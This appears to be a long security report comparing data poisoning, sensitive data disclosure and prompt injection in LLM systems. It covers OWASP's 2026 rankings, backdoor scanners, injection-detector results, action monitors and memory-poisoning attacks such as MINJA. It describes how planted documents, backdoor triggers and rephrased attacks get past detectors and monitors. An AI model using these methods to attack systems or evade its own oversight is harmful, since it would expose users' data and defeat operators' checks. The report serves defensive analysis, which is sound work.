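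In November 2026, Dent (2026) reported in *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* that a flaw in the coding agent Grok Build had let sensitive data leak from thousands of users, including its maker, SpaceXSI. The leak affected real users, not just a test account. It would count as an attack rather than an accident if someone deliberately took the data, but the number of people exposed does not show whether anyone did.

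### Who has reason to publish

Most of the disclosed flaws came from companies that sell security products or services. When Aim published EchoLeak, it was already offering temporary protections to clients whose AI agents might have similar flaws. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that, after the Lockdown Mode bypass, Check Point advised organisations to get a clearer view of how their staff use AI and to look beyond the model's own security. Security MEA's *ChatGPT Data‑Leak Flaw Forces Rethink of AI Vendor Security* concluded from the earlier Check Point finding that AI needs "an independent security layer on top", which is the kind of security Check Point sells.

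A company's commercial interest is more likely to affect which flaws it looks for and how it describes them than whether its findings are correct. Microsoft thanked Aim for its report, and OpenAI changed its products after several of the other reports. Describing EchoLeak as the "first zero-click attack" or as a "variant of a known problem" is defensible, but the first description attracts more attention.

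AI companies, by contrast, gain from announcing that they have fixed a flaw and that no customer suffered, but gain little from describing flaws that nobody else knows about. Data protection law can require them to report an accident that exposes personal data, but usually not a weakness that engineers find and repair before anyone exploits it. OpenAI had fixed the hidden outbound channel by 20 February 2026, but Check Point's report did not appear until 30 March. If no outside researcher had found the same flaw, the public might never have heard of it.

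Victims may also stay silent. A company that has lost confidential files must weigh the value of warning the public against embarrassment and possible lawsuits, and many people whose data is lost will never know. Accidents are easier to notice when ordinary users see the evidence on their screens, as they did in March 2023.

Some products also get more scrutiny than others. Four of the six rows in the table concern ChatGPT, but this doesn't mean ChatGPT is less secure than its competitors. It has hundreds of millions of users, so a flaw in it matters to more people and brings more publicity to whoever finds it. A small company's chatbot may have no reported flaws because nobody has examined it.

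## Practitioner rankings set against incident counts

Reports of individual flaws depend on who looked for them and who chose to publish, so they can't show how the three weaknesses compare overall. The best-known comparison comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security. In August 2026, OWASP released the third edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of security risks, and for the first time checked practitioners' votes against thousands of incident records. The votes and the records gave similar results for sensitive data disclosure but very different results for prompt injection.

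### How OWASP makes the list

The first two editions relied on the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, told the software-security company ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the work began. The project has close ties to the security industry. OWASP (2026) named four companies as new sponsors in September, including the AI-security company WitnessAI, and Wilson is an executive at the security company Exabeam.

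The table lists each edition's rankings for the three weaknesses and for two other risks that now rank above poisoning. "Supply chain" covers models, data and software from outside suppliers. "Excessive agency" means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. SecureLayer7's *OWASP Top 10 LLM And GenAI Security Risks And Preventions* compares the first two editions, and Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) compares the last two.

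| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |

Supply chain and poisoning each fell one place between 2025 and 2026 because excessive agency overtook them. The poisoning entry has also broadened since 2023, when it covered only training data, to include tampering with the model itself. Poisoning's fall therefore doesn't mean that practitioners now consider it less dangerous.

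For the 2026 edition, OWASP collected 7,714 records from public databases of software vulnerabilities and from a database of harm involving AI. Automated classifiers found that 6,639 of them contained enough detail to sort by type of risk. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. The project's leaders said that one noisy year of data should not override the practitioners' judgement, but that a quarter was enough to move an entry when the two differed widely.

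OWASP calls all these records incidents, but an entry in a vulnerability database may describe a flaw that nobody exploited. The total therefore probably mixes accidents, disclosed flaws and harmful attacks, and it is not a count of victims.

### Where the votes and the records disagreed

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but that it would have missed the top ten if OWASP had used only the incident data. Sensitive data disclosure ranked similarly in the vote and the incident data, and Citadelo reports that OWASP has more confidence in that entry than in any other. Excessive agency also ranked high in both.

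Misinformation, which OWASP defines as false or misleading output that seems credible enough to act on, showed the opposite pattern to prompt injection. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) calls this the widest gap on the list. As a result, misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh.

Where the votes and the incident records agree, they don't independently confirm each other, because practitioners read about public incidents. A run of well-publicised leaks could raise disclosure in both the vote and the incident counts.

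It is also unclear how OWASP combined the two. Suppose it had simply averaged each risk's two ranks:

score = 0.75 × (rank in the vote) + 0.25 × (rank in the incident data)

Injection came first in the vote and eleventh or lower in the data, so its score would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. If disclosure came second in both, its lower score of 2 would have put it first. OWASP must therefore have used another method, such as combining shares of votes and incidents, or adjusted the result by judgement. Invicti's account suggests judgement, because it gives OWASP's explanation for the low incident count as the main reason that injection kept the top place.

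Invicti, Citadelo and Infosecurity Magazine do not report where poisoning ranked in the incident data. Invicti describes sharp disagreement between the practitioner and incident rankings only for injection and misinformation, so poisoning's two ranks were probably closer together. Even an exact rank would not show how often attackers tamper with training data. OWASP's entry also includes tampered models, which could raise the rank. A poisoned model's false answers look like ordinary mistakes, so a classifier might reasonably file them as misinformation, which would lower it.

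### The case for strong defence

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Laboratory results give this explanation some support, since attack success rates for leading models fell sharply during 2026.

However, Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that in June 2026 another OWASP researcher, Ariel Fogel, called injection an "unresolved problem".

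Excessive agency ranks high in the incident data, which suggests that companies have not widely limited what a fooled model can do. Those limits are OWASP's main advice, and defences could still be working if companies had adopted them. Disclosure also remains near the top of the incident data, even though companies work hard to prevent it.

More security work can increase the number of recorded flaws. Researchers can register a flaw in a vulnerability database before anyone has exploited it, so entries should increase as more people search for injection flaws. But security teams fix some flaws privately before release, and those never appear in the database.

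Some summaries claim more than the data support. Citadelo writes that exploitation of prompt injection in live systems is becoming increasingly rare, but records collected for a single edition can't show a trend. Invicti writes that low counts "mean the defenses are working", but counts would also be low if few criminals had tried.

OWASP also interprets the two large gaps between rankings and incident counts in different ways. It takes the many misinformation incidents as a sign that voters underestimated that risk, and the few injection incidents as a sign that defenders are containing a serious risk. Both interpretations may be right, but the incident counts alone are not enough to confirm either.

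### Other explanations for the gap

Another possible explanation is that vulnerability databases are poorly suited to recording prompt injection. A typical entry names a product, the affected versions and often a fix. EchoLeak received an entry because Microsoft had a specific flaw in Copilot to fix. A model's tendency to follow planted instructions is harder to record because it affects many products and has no complete fix. A company that fixes a problem on its own servers may also see no need for an entry.

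The position of misinformation suggests that the choice of databases affects the order. Maintainers of vulnerability databases have little reason to list a chatbot's factual errors, so most of the misinformation records probably came from the AI-harm database. If OWASP had used a different mix of records from the two kinds of database, the order might have been quite different.

Labelling could matter even more, because a single event can be both an injection and a disclosure. If a hidden instruction makes a bank's chatbot send a customer's statement to a stranger, and the chatbot can send messages without permission, the incident also involves excessive agency. A classifier that had to choose one label could reasonably choose any of the three.

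Suppose 100 such records all began with planted text, and 60 ended in a leak, 30 in an unauthorised action and 10 in something else. Sorting them by route would count all 100 as injections, while sorting by outcome would count 60 as disclosures, 30 as excessive agency and at most 10 as injections. These numbers are invented, but OWASP's definitions allow this kind of shift. Infosecurity Magazine describes injection as a route to disclosure, and defines excessive agency to include harmful actions that follow from manipulated output.

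None of the published summaries explains how OWASP's classifiers handled these overlaps. Labelling incidents by outcome would explain the high counts for disclosure and excessive agency as well as the low count for injection, whereas the defence explanation accounts only for the low count for injection.

Another OWASP report from 2026, on agents, adds to the doubt. It links nearly every category of agent risk to registered vulnerabilities, vendors' warnings or reports of breaches. The news site Help Net Security covered it under the headline *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. The Top 10 covers more than agents, so the two reports don't directly contradict each other. But if injection causes most agent failures, it would be surprising for it to be rare in a broad collection of incidents sorted by cause.

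Under-reporting could also explain the gap, but since it surely affects all the risks, it would do so only if injections go unreported more often than disclosures. This is plausible because a company may discover that files have leaked without finding the planted text that caused the leak, or may announce the leak without giving the cause. OWASP also set aside 1,075 records, about 14% of the total, because they lacked detail. If injections are over-represented among vague reports, leaving those records out would lower the injection count.

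Finally, practitioners may overestimate the risk of prompt injection. It was an early and memorable weakness of language models, and many security companies sell protection against it. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* argues that security specialists are used to thinking about attackers, whereas many recorded failures involve no attacker. Mend.io adds that these failures are the most expensive, but a ranking by number of incidents does not measure their cost.

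The same distinction also supports the practitioners' ranking, because risk depends on how much damage an event does as well as how often it happens. If 1,000 wrong answers cost the bank £100 each, the total is £100,000. A single injection that moved £1 million would cost ten times as much, but the wrong answers would rank far higher in a count of incidents. Voters may also be considering future agents with more access to money and files, which past incidents cannot reflect.

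### Data that could separate the explanations

Several of these explanations could be true together, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction | Useful data |
|---|---|---|
| Strong defence | Attackers try often, and succeed more often against weakly defended systems | Attempts, blocked attempts and successes at companies with different defences |
| Unsuitable databases | Injection ranks higher in breach reports than in vulnerability databases | A separate ranking for each source |
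| Labelling by outcome | Injection rises when someone sorts the same records by route | Separate labels for the route and the outcome of each record |
| Under-reporting | Private records contain many injections that never became public | Audits of a random sample of companies |
| Overestimated risk | Attempts are few or do little damage, even where defences are weak | Attempts and losses at weakly defended companies |

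The labelling test would take the least work. OWASP already holds the 6,639 records, and two people could independently label a random sample to see how often the classifiers had labelled a record by its outcome rather than its route. Ranking each source separately would also need no new data.

Counting blocked attempts is harder, because a company can only record the attacks it recognises, and the ones it misses matter most. Testers could reduce this problem by sending harmless hidden instructions to systems whose owners had agreed to take part. This would measure how well defences work, but not how often criminals attack.

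A new European law will produce some of the missing reports. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn a national response team within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in their product (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is …*). A fuller report must follow within 72 hours. The law covers products but not how companies set them up, so it would not apply to a bank that gave a sound chatbot too much access to its payment system.

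### Whether these are the three main weaknesses

The top three risks in OWASP's 2026 ranking are prompt injection, sensitive data disclosure and excessive agency. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that excessive agency rose because agents with memory, tools and permissions have replaced the simple chat programs of 2024. Citadelo's example of excessive agency is a tool that only needs to read and summarise email but can also send it.

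Excessive agency differs in kind from injection and poisoning because it is a weakness in a system's design that determines how much harm an attack or error can do. It hardly applies to a chatbot that only displays text. OWASP recognises this difference in the new edition of its list. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) describes a diagram in that edition that arranges the ten risks in rings, with entry routes on the outside, amplifiers in the middle and final impacts at the centre. Excessive agency is in the middle ring, although a dashed outline marks it as belonging to more than one ring.

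Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes the high rank of excessive agency. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it could make it less secure. His objection is mainly to the restrictions, and it doesn't account for the incidents that placed excessive agency high in the data.

Supply chain risk, ranked fourth, overlaps with poisoning. *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, which SC Media produced with OWASP, includes poisoned models and training data from outside suppliers under that heading. If the bank downloads a model with a backdoor, that could count under either entry. The separate ranks may therefore understate how seriously practitioners take poisoning overall.

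Other entries on the list also cover disclosure. Hidden context exposure, in eighth place, includes leaked system prompts. Vector and embedding weaknesses, in ninth, include leaks between customers whose documents share a retrieval database. Disclosure's share of the incident data would be larger if OWASP counted these entries with it.

In the 2023 post for the NCSC, Martin R pairs prompt injection with data poisoning. The pairing makes sense as a list of ways to attack a model, but it would be a poor guide for a bank deciding what to protect, because many leaks involve no attack on the model.

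Model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model's abilities by sending it many queries, is another candidate for third place. In 2023 it had its own entry, "model theft", in tenth place, and the 2026 edition includes it under unbounded consumption, the excessive use of computing resources. Extraction mainly threatens the company that owns the model. Disclosure is more relevant to customers, whose account details are at stake, and a broad definition of disclosure would include a stolen model as proprietary information.

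Misinformation would rank above data poisoning, sensitive data disclosure and prompt injection if the only criterion were how often something goes wrong. But most misinformation occurs without an attacker, so it fits more clearly on a list of chatbot failures than on a list of security weaknesses. When attackers do cause it, they usually use poisoning or injection.

The case for keeping poisoning among the main three is that it covers a kind of risk the others leave out. Eric points out that six of OWASP's ten risks, including the top three, arise while a system handles a single request. Supply chain and poisoning risks affect models and data that persist between requests, so limits on a single request cannot replace checks on where those models and data came from. Before reading the new edition, Eric had listed injection, excessive permissions and revealing too much as the three risks that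 seemed most important. The list matched OWASP's top three, and Eric had not thought of poisoning.

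## Attacker access, detection and repair compared

The checks a bank needs depend on what an attacker must control, how soon the damage appears and whether anyone can undo it, so the bank can't choose them from rankings and incident counts. Data poisoning, disclosure and prompt injection differ on all three points.

### What an attacker has to control

Vassilev and colleagues list four capabilities that an attacker of a generative AI system may have:

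- Training data control means inserting or changing some of the examples a model learns from. Attackers use it for data poisoning.
- Query access means sending requests to the model. It is enough for direct prompt injection and for extracting a system prompt.
- Resource control means changing the documents or web pages that a system reads while it answers. Attackers use it for indirect prompt injection.
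- Model control means changing the weights, for example through a public fine-tuning service or in a downloaded copy. Attackers use it for model poisoning and to remove refusal training.

An attacker may need only a free account for query access, and only an email to the victim for resource control. Training data control can be cheap too, but the attacker has to wait for a developer to collect the text and train on it, and filters may remove the text first. Control over a hosted chatbot's weights is hard to get, but an attacker can publish an altered model and wait for someone to download it.

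Some attacks need two capabilities. If a backdoor's trigger is a rare string that users would never type, the attacker needs control of training data to plant the backdoor and either query access or resource control to trigger it. A single web page can give an attacker both resource control and control of training data, because a chatbot may fetch the page and a crawler may collect it for the next model's training data.

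The list of four capabilities fits disclosure least well. Query access is enough to extract memorised text, but the Samsung leaks and the ChatGPT fault of March 2023 involved no attacker. The thieves that Moore's team caught at three AI providers needed none of the four capabilities, since they copied prompts from the providers' computers. A longer list by Natanzi and Tang fits disclosure better because it includes an "insider or operator" with privileged access to logs, prompts and stored data. An intruder who breaks into a provider may gain much the same access.

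### The three weaknesses side by side

| | Data poisoning | Sensitive data disclosure | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Control of some training data | Query access, access to logs or traffic, or no attacker at all | Query access (direct) or control of something the system reads (indirect) |
| Delay before effect | Until the next model is trained and released, and longer if a backdoor waits for its trigger | None, though misuse may come weeks later | Usually none once the model reads the text |
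| Persistence | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | Permanent for anyone who kept a copy | Until the text leaves the context window or someone deletes its source |
| Visible signs | Often none without the trigger | Often none, but sometimes a stranger's data on screen or a login with a stolen password | Sometimes an unexpected action, but the answer may look normal |
| Detection | Provenance checks, data filters, backdoor scanners | Canaries, output monitoring | Input classifiers, action logs |
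| Repair | Retrain, or return to an earlier model | Close the route and revoke whatever can be revoked | Remove the text, narrow permissions, reverse the actions |

Poisoning is especially hard to investigate because the web page containing the poisoned text may have disappeared by the time the model misbehaves. The developer therefore needs a record of exactly what the model trained on. An injection is easier to trace if the operator kept a copy of the context window, because the copy includes the planted text.

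### Checking data and scanning models

Developers can look for poison in the training data, in the finished model or while the model is in use.

The simplest check on data uses a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. As Vassilev and colleagues explain, the publisher of a dataset posts the hashes, and the developer recalculates them after downloading and checks that they match. This detects the change if an attacker buys a web address listed in the dataset and replaces the page, but it can't detect poisoned data that was already there when the publisher calculated the hash.

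In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) built a scanner that looks for backdoors in finished models. It relies on their finding that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, often including the trigger. The scanner collects 510 outputs from a model under different settings, picks out fragments that recur and tests them as possible triggers. A real trigger makes the model give little weight to the rest of the prompt and produce output that is less random and very different from its usual answer. The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of one is often enough to activate the backdoor.

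The researchers tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It found 36 of 41 backdoors (88%) that made a model repeat a fixed phrase, and five of six that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13.

The 88% may not hold for other backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that two earlier scanners performed worse on these models than their papers had reported, and the new scanner could likewise perform worse on other models. The test models also learned their backdoors during fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether a model would reveal poisoned documents if a few hundred were in its pretraining data.

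Triggers that are topics instead of fixed phrases pose another problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to a subject discussed in a particular tone. Only one of the 512 samples researchers drew from the model concerned the subject, and even that one would not have activated the backdoor. They tested the idea behind the scanner, not the complete program, but a scanner can't pick out a trigger that the model hardly ever produces.

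*Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a summary by Microsoft, which employs the scanner's developers, recommends the scanner as one defence among several. It also notes that the scanner needs the model's files, so a bank that rents a chatbot over the internet can't use it.

Conventional malware hidden in a model's files is easier to find than a learned backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, including one that, when loaded, gave an attacker control of the user's computer. Ordinary malware scanners look for such code, but they can't detect a backdoor in the weights.

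Defenders can also monitor the model's internal activity while it runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which simple probes detected triggered behaviour with an AUC above 0.99, although their training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Such a probe can flag the use of a backdoor even if nobody has found the trigger. The researchers had planted the backdoor themselves, so the result does not show how often probes would detect unknown ones.

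### Why most alarms can be false

A filter for training data can be very accurate and still be wrong about nearly everything it flags. Suppose 250 of a developer's 260 million documents are poisoned, the same number that planted a backdoor in laboratory tests. A filter that caught all 250 and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the clean documents would flag about 260,000 clean ones.

- Clean documents: 260,000,000 − 250 = 259,999,750
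- False alarms: 259,999,750 × 0.001 ≈ 260,000
- Poisoned share of flagged documents: 250 ÷ (250 + 260,000) ≈ 0.00096

Only about one flagged document in a thousand is poisoned. Checking them all at one a minute would take about 4,300 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the filter could wrongly flag only about one clean document in a million.

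However, the developer could delete everything the filter flagged without reading it, which would remove all the poison and lose only 0.1% of the data. The loss might still matter if the false alarms were concentrated in one subject, such as computer security, because the model would then learn less about it.

Real filters also miss some poisoned documents. A filter that caught 90% would let 25 of the 250 through, which is too few for Souly and colleagues' attack, since it failed even with 100. But an attacker who expected such a filter could plant 2,500 documents to get 250 past it.

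### Detecting leaks

Canaries can't reveal an attacker who only reads data. Output monitoring checks what leaves the system. An operator can search replies for known secrets and can also have a second model judge whether an action would leak data.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a separate model, rather than a person, checks each action before it runs. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* reports that the check missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial data leaks. Real leaks may be harder or easier to recognise.

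Monitoring is weakest when no single output contains the secret. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, researchers trained an adversary that recovered complete Social Security numbers from agents that resembled commercial products and ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers conclude that refusal training and output filters are not enough, and that protecting such secrets may require a mathematical limit on how much the model's output can reveal.

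### Detecting injections

An input classifier reads text before the chatbot's model does and blocks it if it looks like an attack. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested seven of these detectors and measured how often they blocked harmless prompts about subjects such as security and system prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 collections of attacks and harmless text. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested nine detectors on long documents.

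The table compares results for two published detectors, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and one from the security company ProtectAI. The last row gives results for a probe that Fomin built.

| Detector | Test | Attacks caught | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | Shire and Kim | 86% | 22% (security-related prompts) |
| ProtectAI | Fomin, indirect injections | 8% | 4.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Shire and Kim | 37% | 15% (security-related prompts) |
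| Prompt Guard 2 | Fomin, indirect injections | 37% | 0.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | *LongPIBench*, research papers | 100% | 75% |
| Fomin's probe | Fomin, indirect injections | 53% | 3.7% |

ProtectAI's detector caught 86% of attacks in Shire and Kim's test but 8% of the indirect injections in Fomin's. This may be because many of Shire and Kim's attacks were instructions of the kind a user might type, while Fomin's were hidden in material such as emails and code. Prompt Guard 2 flagged almost no harmless text in Fomin's test but flagged three-quarters of the clean research papers. A bank therefore can't rely on a published rate unless the test used text like its own.

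Detectors performed worst on long documents. Of the nine detectors tested in *LongPIBench*, five either flagged every clean research paper or missed every attack. PIShield, which best balanced false alarms against missed attacks, flagged no clean documents but missed 34% of the attacks in research papers and 45% of those in CVs.

Fomin traces part of the problem to the way developers test detectors. When training and test examples came from the same collections, one probe's AUC was 0.996. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin tested the probe only on collections it had not been trained on, probably because the probe had partly learned what each collection looked like.

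False alarms are also hard to eliminate through training. The best detector that Shire and Kim trained had an F1 score of 0.988 and wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary prompts, but it flagged 31% of the harmless security-related prompts they took from public collections. No sensitivity setting brought that rate down to 10% while keeping the F1 score at 0.95 or above, because the detector assigned high confidence to many of its mistakes.

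Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless security-related examples to the training data. False alarms fell from 48% to 0.1% on similar prompts that they had written themselves, but barely changed on prompts from public collections, from 31.4% to 31.0%. A developer who tested only on their own prompts would have thought the problem was solved. The test prompts were deliberately difficult, so a bank's customers would probably trigger far fewer false alarms.

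Even a low false-alarm rate can block many legitimate messages. Suppose the bank's chatbot receives a million messages a day, of which ten are attacks. A detector that catches 37% of attacks and flags 0.4% of harmless messages would stop about four attacks and block about 4,000 legitimate messages. A false alarm on a live message does more harm than one in training data, because a customer is waiting for an answer.

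The catch rate may also overstate the protection. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a test of attacks against both live models and three published detectors. The detectors let through most of the attacks that worked on the models. Rewriting the attacks as harmless-sounding prose made the detectors miss nearly all of them.

Software that checks an agent's actions doesn't need to recognise the attack, because it can detect an unusual payment whatever text caused it. Claude Code's auto mode checks both inputs and actions. A probe scans files, web pages and tool results for injections, and adds a warning to the context window if it finds one. A second model then checks what the agent tries to do.

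BestHub reports that the action check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real requests within Anthropic and missed 17% of 52 actions that went further than the user wanted. Those 52 actions were not injections, and the sample is so small that the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a significantly higher miss rate, partly because the system didn't check the agent's edits to files.

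People may block fewer dangerous commands than the action check does. The software site Hyrax reports a comparison in which human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the action check blocked 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. The bank would therefore do better to ask customers to confirm only important actions, such as payments to new accounts.

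### Repairing the damage

The most reliable way to repair a poisoned model is to go back to a version from before the poisoning and retrain it without the bad data. If the invented bank kept the model it had before fine-tuning on the fraudsters' conversations, it can repeat the fine-tuning without those conversations. If the poison entered during pretraining, the developer would need to pay for another pretraining run, and the bank might have to switch to a different model in the meantime.

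Further training is cheaper but less reliable, especially if the developer doesn't know what the backdoor does. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, training a model on inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour made its backdoor harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that even after a model is withdrawn, modified versions and offline copies may stay in use. Its review also found no public case in which forensic analysis had confirmed a learned backdoor in a released model, so there is little experience of repairing one outside the laboratory.

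Nobody can take back a disclosed secret, but the owner can sometimes make it useless. A bank can cancel a stolen password in minutes, though issuing a new account number is more trouble. It can't change a customer's medical history or the fact that they were in debt.

The bank also has to prevent further leaks, and the right repair depends on where the data was held. Natanzi and Tang point out that a defence against memorisation won't stop retrieval from fetching documents that a user shouldn't see. Access rules on the document store won't protect a password written into the system prompt. Natanzi and Tang advise developers to assume that users may recover a system prompt, and to keep secrets out of it.

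Removing planted text stops one injection but leaves the model just as likely to follow the next. Restricting the agent's permissions also protects against later injections. An agent that can only read files, for example, cannot carry out a hidden instruction to delete them. The system designs described earlier restrict payments and outgoing data in the same way. If an agent does delete files, the owner can restore them from offline backups. Other completed actions have to be repaired separately, such as by reversing a transfer or replacing a password that the agent sent out.

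### Attacks that combine weaknesses

An attack can exploit one weakness after another. In an example from Natanzi and Tang, an attacker plants a document with a disguised instruction in a retrieval store. A chatbot fetches it, reveals its system prompt and then uses a tool that it should never have had permission to use. The operator can try to stop this by checking the document, the outgoing text or the tool request. If all these checks fail, the operator has to remove the document, replace any secrets in the prompt and reduce the tool's permissions. Treating the incident only as a leak would leave the document in the store, where it could affect the next user.

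Poisoning can also cause disclosure. In 2022, Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that an attacker who adds poisoned examples to a training set can make the model leak more about other people's records in the same set. The attacker doesn't need to see those records beforehand. This is a particular concern for companies that fine-tune a model on both private records and material from the public.

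More recent experiments concern agents. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) examines backdoors that make an agent send out private data through its tools. It notes that triggers can now be natural phrases that blend in with ordinary requests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes an agent that read stored memories and sent them out in requests disguised as ordinary retrieval. The experiment had no real victims, but it shows why a bank shouldn't assume that a request to a familiar tool is safe.

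Bullwinkel and colleagues' backdoor scanner relies on memorisation, which also exposes private data. A model trained to memorise less might therefore leak fewer customer records but be harder to scan for backdoors. Nobody appears to have measured this trade-off.

### Planted documents and false memories

A document planted in a retrieval store can last much longer than a single malicious email. Every user whose question matches it may receive an answer based on it, until someone finds and deletes it. Natanzi and Tang recommend labelling documents by source, restricting which sources the system may use and filtering documents again when it retrieves them. A record of which documents went into each answer would also let the bank find everyone who received an answer based on the planted document.

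Long-term memory can preserve an injection after its source is gone. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page on travel disruption, where hidden text names a company as the official provider for emergency bookings. The assistant saves this as a fact. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends the company. As with data poisoning, the attack takes effect after a delay, but the model's weights are unchanged.

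In MINJA, an attack researchers presented in 2025, the attacker planted false memories by sending ordinary queries, without direct access to the memory store. More than 95% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and the planted records produced the attacker's result more than 70% of the time. The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, all small or old by the standards of late 2026. TechRadar also cites a later paper's objection that the conditions were idealised.

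Forcepoint proposes storing each memory with its source, a risk score and a note of whether the user confirmed it. If a new memory contradicts an old one, the software would ask the user before saving it. This check would catch a false replacement for the bank's phone number more easily than a false claim about something the assistant had no memories of. TechRadar notes that the assistant would still trust any false memory that got through.

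Attention, the mechanism by which a model weights some parts of its input more than others, may also provide a warning. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that when attempts to plant a memory succeeded, the model had given relatively more attention to the attacker's text than to the rest of the document. The pattern depended on the model's design, so a monitor that uses it might need adjusting for each new model.

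A false memory is easier to remove than a backdoor, because the operator can clear it without retraining. But hash checks and backdoor scanners won't find it, since the model is unchanged. Copies may also remain in automatic summaries and shared user profiles, and unless the operator clears those too, the assistant can learn the false fact again.
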